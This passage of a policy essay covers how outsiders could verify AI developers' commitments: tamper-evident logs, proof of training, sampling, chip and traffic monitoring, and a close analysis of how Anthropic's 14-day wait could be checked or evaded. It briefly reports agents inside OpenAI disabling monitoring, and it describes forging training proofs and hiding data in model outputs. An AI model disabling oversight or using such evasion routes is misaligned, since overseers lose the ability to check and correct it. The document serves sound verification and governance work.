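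A root that the regulator received on 20 March proves that the entries existed by that date, so the developer can't have invented them in June. It doesn't prove that anything happened on the dates in the entries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests establishing an earliest possible date for the work by making it depend on a value that the verifier supplies. If the regulator issues a random number on 1 April and the developer uses it to shuffle its training data, training that follows that order can't have started before 1 April.

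The developer should also have to send a root at fixed times, such as every hour, even if nothing has happened. A missing root would immediately show that logging had stopped. This seems worthwhile now that agents inside OpenAI have disabled the company's monitoring.

### Testing whether a record is true

A hash can show that a training record hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the record was true. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) was an early proposal to use hashes to let someone check a network's training afterwards, in full or in selected parts. The paper acknowledges that the method guarantees only that the training used the data provided, not that the data were harmless.

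The verifier does the check by repeating some of the training. Developers save checkpoints of a model's weights at intervals during training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes a proof of learning as a record containing the training data, these checkpoints, and a list of which data produced each one. The verifier picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the weights saved at its start, trains on the listed data, and compares the result with the weights saved at its end. The two needn't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them.

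This works only if a false record takes about as much effort to make as a true one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) credits Jia and colleagues with formalising proof of learning in 2021, and describes how later researchers produced false proofs with little effort. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, responded with a stricter version called proof of training data. The developer commits in advance to a random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the data. Fixing the order beforehand makes it much harder for a forger to invent a path between two sets of weights by choosing data that lead from one to the other.

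Choi and colleagues also use the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just seen, so a genuine checkpoint should do unusually well on data from the training segment that has just ended. Together, the tests caught every attack on proof of learning known at the time. However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that Choi and colleagues tried only one attack at a time, not combinations.

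Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap today. In many runs the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had paused this kind of training in 2026. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generated the data instead. They also warn that a dishonest developer could submit "training" code that merely copies in finished weights hidden among the data. A verifier can check that the code has the normal structure of training, but it is unclear which checks would rule out every forgery.

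Replaying a model's answers is closer to practical. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a verifier can reproduce them exactly if the developer records the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. This would help verify promises about internal use. If a developer claims its staff were using last year's model in March, a verifier can run the logged prompts through that model and check whether it gives the logged answers.

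### How many segments to check

Re-running everything would cost as much as the original work, so a verifier samples. If a log has $N$ segments, $F$ of them false, and the verifier checks $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-F}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

If 10 of a log's 1,000 segments are false, checking 100 at random finds at least one of them about 65% of the time, because each has about a 90% chance of being left out of the sample and $0.9^{10}$ is about 0.35. Checking 300 raises the chance of detection to 97%. The developer must finalize the log before it learns which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could make sure those segments are true.

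| What the developer did | Chance of detection, 100 checks | Chance of detection, 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified 10 of 1,000 logged segments | 65% | 97% |
| Falsified 1 of 1,000 logged segments | 10% | 30% |
| Ran 10 more segments and never logged them | 0% | 0% |

The number of checks needed for a large log depends on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the log's length. Cankaya calculates that if one entry in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding a problem, whether the log has a million entries or a billion.

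Dividing a training run into more segments can therefore reduce the compute needed to check it. Re-running 300 of 1,000 equal segments takes 30% of the original run's compute. If the developer divides the same run into 100,000 segments, re-running 300 takes 0.3% and still has a 95% chance of catching a false segment if 1% of them are false. But the developer then needs 100,000 checkpoints, which at two terabytes each fill 200 petabytes, four times the data OpenAI has been searching to reconstruct its agents' activity. The developer could instead keep every hundredth checkpoint, store only hashes of the others, and regenerate a missing one on request. This requires exact replay, since a single changed digit gives a completely different hash.

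Random checks can easily miss a lie confined to one entry. A forger might join the records of two training runs and present them as one, leaving a single false segment where they meet. To catch this, Baker and colleagues propose testing every segment in a way that takes little computation, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. A single entry, such as the date staff first used a model, may also determine whether a developer kept a history-dependent commitment, so a verifier should open every entry of that kind rather than a sample.

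A high chance of detection also does not deter anyone by itself. In the earlier example, a developer gained $4 billion by skipping a promised pause. If the verifier has a 65% chance of catching the breach, the penalty must exceed about $6.2 billion to make it unprofitable. At 97%, the penalty must still exceed about $4.1 billion.

### Work that never entered the log

The last row of the table describes the central difficulty. A developer that trains during a promised pause has no reason to log the training, so a verifier could confirm that every log entry is true and still miss the violation.

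Baker and colleagues break verification into separate tasks. A verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheater will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so excellent proofs of training achieve little if nobody looks for undeclared work.

A verifier can try to account for how a developer used its chips, even though nobody can list everything the developer might have done in secret. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and harder to hide than files. If declared work accounts for nearly all the available time on all of a developer's chips, too little is left for a large secret run.

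This requires an inventory of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. Baker and colleagues also propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Chips already in use are numerous and harder to trace. One estimate they cite put Nvidia's 2024 shipments of the H100 alone at 1.5 to 2 million.

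An inventory also needs a defined range of chips and a minimum site size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement must specify which types of chip it tracks, and leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of its own analysis. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could work together on one large training run, so inspectors may have to visit fairly small data centres as well.

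Most of this research assumes that the cheater is a government whose chipmakers and cloud providers will all help it lie. A regulator checking one company has an easier job, because cloud providers, chip suppliers and electricity companies keep their own records, and most would have little reason to falsify them for a customer. California could learn a lot without new technology by comparing a developer's log with its cloud bills. This would work less well for Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own data centres.

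### Accounting for the chips' time

Counting chips is much easier than working out what they did. Imagine a developer with 10,000 chips for 90 days, which gives it 21.6 million chip-hours. Each chip can do at most $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour, but spends much of its time waiting for data. The share of its maximum that it achieves on useful work is its utilisation. Baker and colleagues calculate how much time the declared work explains as

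$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{maximum operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}.$$

If the developer declares $3.11 \times 10^{25}$ operations and the verifier assumes 40% utilisation, the declared work accounts for all 21.6 million chip-hours. But if the developer actually reached 50%, the work took only 17.3 million. That leaves 4.3 million chip-hours, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for the whole 90 days, for something else.

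The verifier could assume 50% utilisation to be safe. An honest developer that managed only 40% would then be unable to explain a fifth of its chips' time and would appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and equipment, so the assumption could be far off. A developer can also inflate its declared work by reporting the same experiment twice or including calculations it never ran.

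Power meters can narrow the range. A verifier can estimate the number of operations from the energy the chips used, or compare the pattern of power use over time with what the declared work should produce. Neither method is simple, because a chip's power use also depends on its temperature, its age and the type of calculation. Putting a sensor on each chip would give the best estimates but could mean making and installing millions of sensors, while using one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

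A promised pause in training may be easier to check, because the verifier only needs to know that the chips couldn't train a large model. Chips training a model together must exchange very large updates, while chips answering questions only need to send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

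Over a connection limited to one gigabit per second, sending two terabytes of updates for a trillion-weight model takes about 4.4 hours, so 10,000 training steps would take five years. The same connection could carry over 600,000 tokens of text a second, even at 200 bytes per token. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a working prototype on AI chips, which its developers tested with honest and dishonest workloads. The limit would have to tighten as engineers learn to train with smaller updates. It also probably suits a pause in pretraining better than one in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating text.

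### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

A log is more likely to be complete if the developer doesn't decide what goes into it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the developer can confirm that no secrets are leaking. Both sides record when each hash arrives.

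The developer stores the traffic and must produce any part the verifier later requests. It fails the check if it can't produce that part or if what it produces doesn't match the hash. Traffic from an undeclared model also leaves hashes, so a random check could force the developer to explain it.

This is promising for commitments about internal use, because staff outside the data centre have to send prompts and receive answers across the monitored boundary. Secret training is harder to catch because it can stay inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues say that their device stops the developer from removing the results of hidden work, but not from doing it. A developer could train a secret model and use it in the same building to help create its successor. Catching that would require sensors on the internal network or an account of how the chips' time was used.

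A developer can leak information by hiding it in small variations in a model's answers that the verifier would accept as rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage, because the verifier would no longer have to accept these variations.

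Similar equipment already exists outside AI. According to Cankaya, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can fit such equipment to any AI data centre. Nobody has yet tested the full AI design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's target is for a complete system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

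### Chips that certify their own work

Chips could also keep the record. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes two features that already exist. Platform attestation shows that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing creates a sealed area inside the chip and lets outsiders verify which code is running there. Baker and colleagues propose extending these features so that chips sign a certificate for every job. The developer could not prevent the signing or delete the certificate.

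The obstacle is security. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own technologies of this kind and those of its competitor AMD. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a separate guarantee processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the processor could produce verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. In principle, a developer could set its chips to refuse to train a new model before a certain date, so outsiders wouldn't have to trust it to wait. But whoever controls such rules could shut down a rival's chips,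 so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Manufacturers would also have to prove that the guarantee processors were sound. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one finished device in every thousand. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the tests would catch at least one about 63% of the time. A single compromised device may be enough to steal a model, and the tests would catch it only 0.1% of the time.

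In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. But in April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed flexHEG claims among the mechanisms that need research and development, along with proof of training and meters built into chips. Lack of money is probably part of the reason. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in general.

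### Checking records without revealing secrets

Hashes reveal almost nothing, but re-running a segment of training requires the weights, data and code that developers guard most closely. To protect these, Baker and colleagues propose a small computer cluster that both sides secure. The verifier supplies and protects the machines so that it can trust the result, and the developer controls what information leaves the cluster, which might be just a yes or no.

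Cankaya would keep everything inside the developer's building. At least three sets of computers from different suppliers would run the same check, with the developer, the verifier and a third party each trusting one of them. The result would leave the building only if it was the same on every set. An embedded evaluator could do much of this with far less equipment, but the developer and the verifier would both have to trust that person.

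A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without showing the verifier's machines the calculation's private inputs. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. Checking only a sample of the model's answers makes this practical. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If no check failed that day, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the model's answers were false or broke the rules. However, current systems usually reveal the model's basic design, and they don't reproduce the exact rounding of real AI chips.

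| Method | Status | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and append-only logs | In use outside AI | Very low |
| Chip counts and cameras | Could start now | Access to every relevant site |
| Attestation and confidential computing | Exist, with security flaws | Replacing chips could cost billions |
| Re-running training segments | Research experiments | The share of training repeated |
| Limits on connections between chips | Working prototype | Minor changes to existing technology |
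| Zero-knowledge proofs of model use | Research prototypes | 803 seconds per proof for a small model |
| Hashing all data centre traffic | Design built from existing parts | A few months for a demonstration |
| Accounting by power sensors | Proposal | Possibly one sensor per chip |
| FlexHEGs | Proposal | Under two years to design and test one version, as of 2024 |

A regulator could therefore require logs and chip counts this year, but most methods for checking whether a log is complete are not yet available. Scher and Thiergart think greater access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for the missing technology.

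### Small breaches and late records

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Even if a verifier could account for 99% of the time on 100,000 chips, the remaining 1% would equal 1,000 chips running continuously, enough for a group of employees to use an unreleased model early or for a short round of extra training. Those chips will achieve more each year as methods improve. Sampling answers has the same weakness. Cankaya's hypothetical fleet handles about 17 billion requests a day, so a limit of 0.028% would still allow nearly five million bad answers a day.

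Accounting for chips can give good evidence of whether a developer paused large-scale training, but very little evidence of whether a few staff waited before using a new model. To check the latter, a verifier needs employees who are willing to speak and records of who had access and when, preferably from a system that the developer can't switch off unnoticed.

A developer also can't timestamp its records retroactively. Hashing 2024 files today proves only that they exist today. A verifier can re-run old training segments to see whether the saved weights follow from the data, but this doesn't show when the training happened, and a forger has more freedom if nobody fixed the random seed beforehand. Outsiders can check some old claims against published system cards, evaluators' notes and any released weights, but these cover only part of the history. If a commitment compares each model with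 its predecessor, the log can fully support a comparison only if it began at least one generation before the newer model.

Developers could start now, before any treaty or new hardware exists, by hashing their checkpoints, job records and access logs every day and leaving the root hashes with an outside body. They could decide later which entries to open. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could save programs and analyse them again when its methods improve. A false entry would then have to pass both today's tests and whatever tests exist when someone opens the log.

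## Checking a waiting period between model generations

The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 is hard to check with any of these methods because it starts and ends inside the company. The wait begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During it, the company will not use that model for capability research, meaning work to make later models stronger. Tech Trenches notes that the wait doesn't apply to work on alignment, security or safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the wait among several steps that Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments.

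Amodei also wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every company at or near the frontier. The two waits differ in more than length, and Häggström (2026) quotes both passages in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

| | Anthropic's own wait | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially |
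| Models covered | Each model that advances the frontier of capabilities | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| What has to wait | Research aimed at improving future models' capabilities | Any use that enhances future frontier models' capabilities |
| Status | Voluntary experiment | Outline with no bill text or sponsor |

The wording matters for activities like generating training data for the next model. The proposed law would clearly cover this, but Anthropic could argue that it isn't research.

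Anthropic also announced in the same essay that it had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

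The six-week delay is harder to check than the 14-day wait because it is measured from a planned start date rather than an actual event. One critic suspected Anthropic of missing its schedule and calling the delay restraint. The company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, before the original start date, so it didn't invent the explanation after missing that date. But a company that already expected to be late could have written the same thing. Chip bookings and work schedules from September would be better evidence.

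### What the wait is for

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei describes this as a spectrum. At one end, models write code that filters training data, which they have done for years. At the other, each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

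Some evidence suggests that the loop has begun to speed up. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions, so outsiders can't fully check that estimate either.

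How much a wait slows development depends on how much the new model would have helped. Staff can still use the previous model in the meantime. If research goes $k$ times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of $d$ days sets the company back by

$$d\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

days of work at the faster speed.

| Research speed with the new model | Lost to a 14-day wait | Lost to a 60-day wait | Lost to a 90-day wait |
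|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Three times as fast | 9.3 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The wait therefore slows research little while each model adds little to it, and more as the loop gets stronger, which is roughly how a control rod should work. But a 14-day wait is very short. Häggström calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations, the waits would delay this by at most 84 days, assuming for the sake of argument that no progress happens during them. If research instead continues during the waits and each new model makes it 25% faster, the delay is about 17 days.

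A better argument for the short wait is that it gives people two weeks to study a model before it influences its successor, but that is still not long. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. The comparison is rough because the investigation covered the whole company rather than one model, but an inquiry of that length would fit within a 90-day wait and not a 60-day one.

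### Turning the promise into questions

To check the promise, a verifier must first know when training was complete. Developers train models in stages and often keep improving a model after staff have started using it. A precise definition of completion would be the time of the last update to the exact weights that researchers later used. Anthropic could establish that time by hashing the weights and sending the hash to an outside body the same day.

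It is less clear which models count. A model could advance Anthropic's own frontier, the public frontier, or the frontier of all models, including those rivals keep secret. Anthropic can't reliably judge the last of these. If new models are compared with Anthropic's own best model, the unreleased Model 2 would presumably have had to wait. It might not have had to wait under the proposed law, because a lead worth about a month of progress may not be "significantly greater".

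Capability research is even harder to separate from safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is strengthening its reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment. A model that can no longer cheat on a training task may learn to do it properly, which makes it both safer and more capable. The purpose of the work therefore doesn't determine whether it counts as capability research.

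A verifier could more easily check where the results went. If code, data or findings from the new model entered the training of the next one during the wait, that would count as using it to develop the next one, whatever the project was called. This rule would also cover some real safety work, such as those improved environments, so an embedded evaluator would need the power to approve exceptions beforehand. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge the boundary.

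Anthropic can shorten or abandon its own wait, since the wait is an experiment. In the passage on the proposed law, Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait but doesn't mention shortening it. If Congress exempts security work, few emergencies should justify a waiver. If one does, the developer should have to file its reason before it uses the model, because a waiver written afterwards would only excuse what it had already done.

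### Two histories of the same release

Suppose a developer has promised a 14-day wait and finishes training a model called Juniper on 1 March 2027. Its researchers must wait until 15 March before using Juniper to improve future models.

| Date | Promise kept | Promise broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Training ends | Training ends |
| 2 March | Safety team starts testing | Safety team starts testing |
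| 5 March | Security team uses Juniper to find flaws in company systems | Researchers use Juniper to speed up the next model's training code, in a project labelled "security" |
| 15 March | Researchers start using Juniper | Researchers openly start using Juniper |
| 20 April | Release | Release |

In the second history, the developer broke the promise by ten days. It releases the same weights in both histories and makes the same public statement that research use began on 15 March. The histories differ in what happened to the next model's code, which nobody can find out by testing Juniper.

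| Step | Evidence needed | Who holds it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends | Job records and a dated hash of the weights | Developer, and an outside body if it received the hash | The hashed version may not be the one staff use |
| Juniper counts as a frontier model | Test scores for Juniper and earlier models | Developer and any outside testers | Weak testing can hide an improvement |
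| Only exempt work happens before 15 March | Prompts, project records and changes to code | Developer | Staff can label capability research as security work |
| Research use begins on 15 March | Access logs that name the model version | Developer, with staff as witnesses | Someone may have used an unlogged copy earlier |
| Release | Public announcement | Everyone | The date reveals nothing about earlier use |

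### What three observers could tell

A newspaper reader on 20 April can't distinguish the two histories and may not even know which promise to check. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and that the delay gave researchers six more weeks, but the six weeks applied to pretraining the next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described the release pause and the pretraining delay separately. Someone who had read only Johnson's article and then saw a new Claude model in December might conclude that Anthropic had broken its commitment to a six-week delay, even though its pretraining schedule hadn't changed.

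A regulator would know more under Amodei's proposal, because companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. The regulator would have had a file on Juniper before 2 March. But in both histories the developer would report safety tests from 2 March, security work from 5 March and research from 15 March. That report would be true only in the first history, and the regulator would need other evidence to show that it was false in the second, such as an employee's message or a list of changes to the training code.

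*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, complains about risk reports in general that nobody has shown how to specify one that a determined company would find hard to game. A longer wait would help. If reports arrive monthly, a regulator will usually read about a 14-day wait only after it has ended, but could still interrupt a breach in the middle of a 60-day wait.

An embedded evaluator with access logs could catch the breach, most quickly by working backwards from the next model. The evaluator would list every change to that model's training code and data between 1 and 15 March and find out which model, if any, produced each one. In the second history, this leads to Juniper's work of 5 March. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, so the evaluator would have many changes to examine, and the logs would have to record which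 version of Claude wrote each one.

Even this evaluator could miss a researcher who asks Juniper for advice during a supposed safety test and then writes the code by hand, unless it reads the conversation. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators with "employee-like access" at Anthropic, but thezvi argues that the labs haven't delivered the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Tech Trenches observes that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs use the new model. Anthropic could fix this quickly by giving that task to one of its existing evaluators.

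A regulator that learned of the breach would also need the power to act on it. In October Anthropic was promoting a draft bill under which evaluators would report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt a release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* puts the threshold at a risk of $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or injured. Using Juniper ten days early would almost never meet that threshold. The November proposal is stronger because regulators could block training and internal use directly. An agency that could set the length of the wait could also give the offender a longer one next time.

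### Restarting or avoiding the clock

As worded, Anthropic's wait covers only the days after training, so a developer could use a nearly finished model before the wait begins. Juniper's researchers might work with a saved checkpoint throughout February, stop on 1 March and resume on 15 March. They would technically have kept the promise, even though Juniper had helped with its successor for a month. A developer could also avoid the wait indefinitely by never declaring that training had ended.

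Continued training also raises the question of whether a waiting period carries over to an updated model. Suppose the developer sets aside the version of 1 March, trains a copy for another 13 days and starts using the much stronger copy on 15 March. If the first version's wait counts for the copy, the wait does not protect anyone from the model researchers use. If every update restarts the wait, a developer that fixes a small safety flaw each week can never use its model for research, and so has a reason to leave flaws unfixed.

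Relabelling is easier. A developer could call Juniper an experimental variant, or train a smaller model on Juniper's answers and use that one instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers as companies, because triggers based on a model's characteristics quickly go out of date and powerful systems often combine several models with other software. The paper isn't about waiting periods, and a wait still has to apply to a particular model. But if the duty falls on the company, renaming a model doesn't take it outside the law, and the regulator can demand a list of every model the company has trained.

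A tighter rule could have these terms:

- The developer may not use any saved version of the model for capability research until a fixed number of days after the last update to that version's weights.
- Small fixes don't restart the clock, but the total improvement since the version that completed its wait must stay below a stated margin.
- Models trained on the new model's outputs have to wait for as long as the new model does.
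- The wait binds every frontier developer that uses the model, whoever made it.

The last term matters more as the wait gets longer. Customers can buy access to Juniper from 20 April, but its developer's researchers couldn't start using it until 30 April with a 60-day wait, or 30 May with a 90-day wait. Without that term, a rival could use Juniper to improve its own models up to 40 days before the developer could. The developer might respond by delaying the release, which Congress may or may not want.

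### Should the law require a wait?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies must slow improvements in capability so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. A mandatory wait does this without requiring anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is. It also spreads the loss across firms. In the two-firm example earlier, each firm lost half as much by slowing down together as by slowing down alone. Häggström criticises Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. His argument is hard to answer for someone who accepts its premise, but it supports stopping altogether much more than it supports a 90-day wait.

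Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing personally supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development, but worries that fear of runaway self-improvement will make all use of AI in AI research look suspect, harming growth and national security. A waiting period only delays such use, but it delays harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Each exemption for a harmless use gives a dishonest developer another way to mislabel a dangerous one.

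The burden of a waiting period may also be hard to reduce. Lawfare, a legal and policy site, points out that AI could automate much of the paperwork of compliance but might do little to ease the burden of a rule that simply requires a developer to wait. That burden would even grow as AI improved, because a developer would lose more research progress by leaving a model idle if it doubles the speed of research than if it increases it by a quarter.

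Critics also say that the rules would protect incumbents. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion, can fund testing and evaluators and withstand a wait much more easily than a lab trying to catch up. The objection is fair for the fixed costs of testing and evaluators, but the wait itself probably favours followers, because a lab that only matches existing models may not have to wait at all. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so losing 45 days could halve a leader's advantage.

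Rivals abroad are a more serious problem, because an American law wouldn't bind them. Amodei says American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. If American companies trained three generations a year, each doubling the speed of research, and waited 90 days each time, they would lose 135 days a year, about three quarters of a six-month lead. If each generation made research only 25% faster, they would lose 54 days, or 30% of that lead. These figures assume that Chinese developers continue at full speed and that American researchers can't usefully rearrange their work around the wait.

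Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow Chinese developers in other ways. He backs three export-control bills for this purpose. His answer is reasonable if the controls work and the lead is closer to twelve months than six. Congress also has a reason to let the agency shorten the wait as well as lengthen it, under the same public filing rules as any other waiver. A fixed 90-day wait would give up the most progress in the years when AI was speeding up research fastest, but those are also the years when people would most need the time to study each new model.
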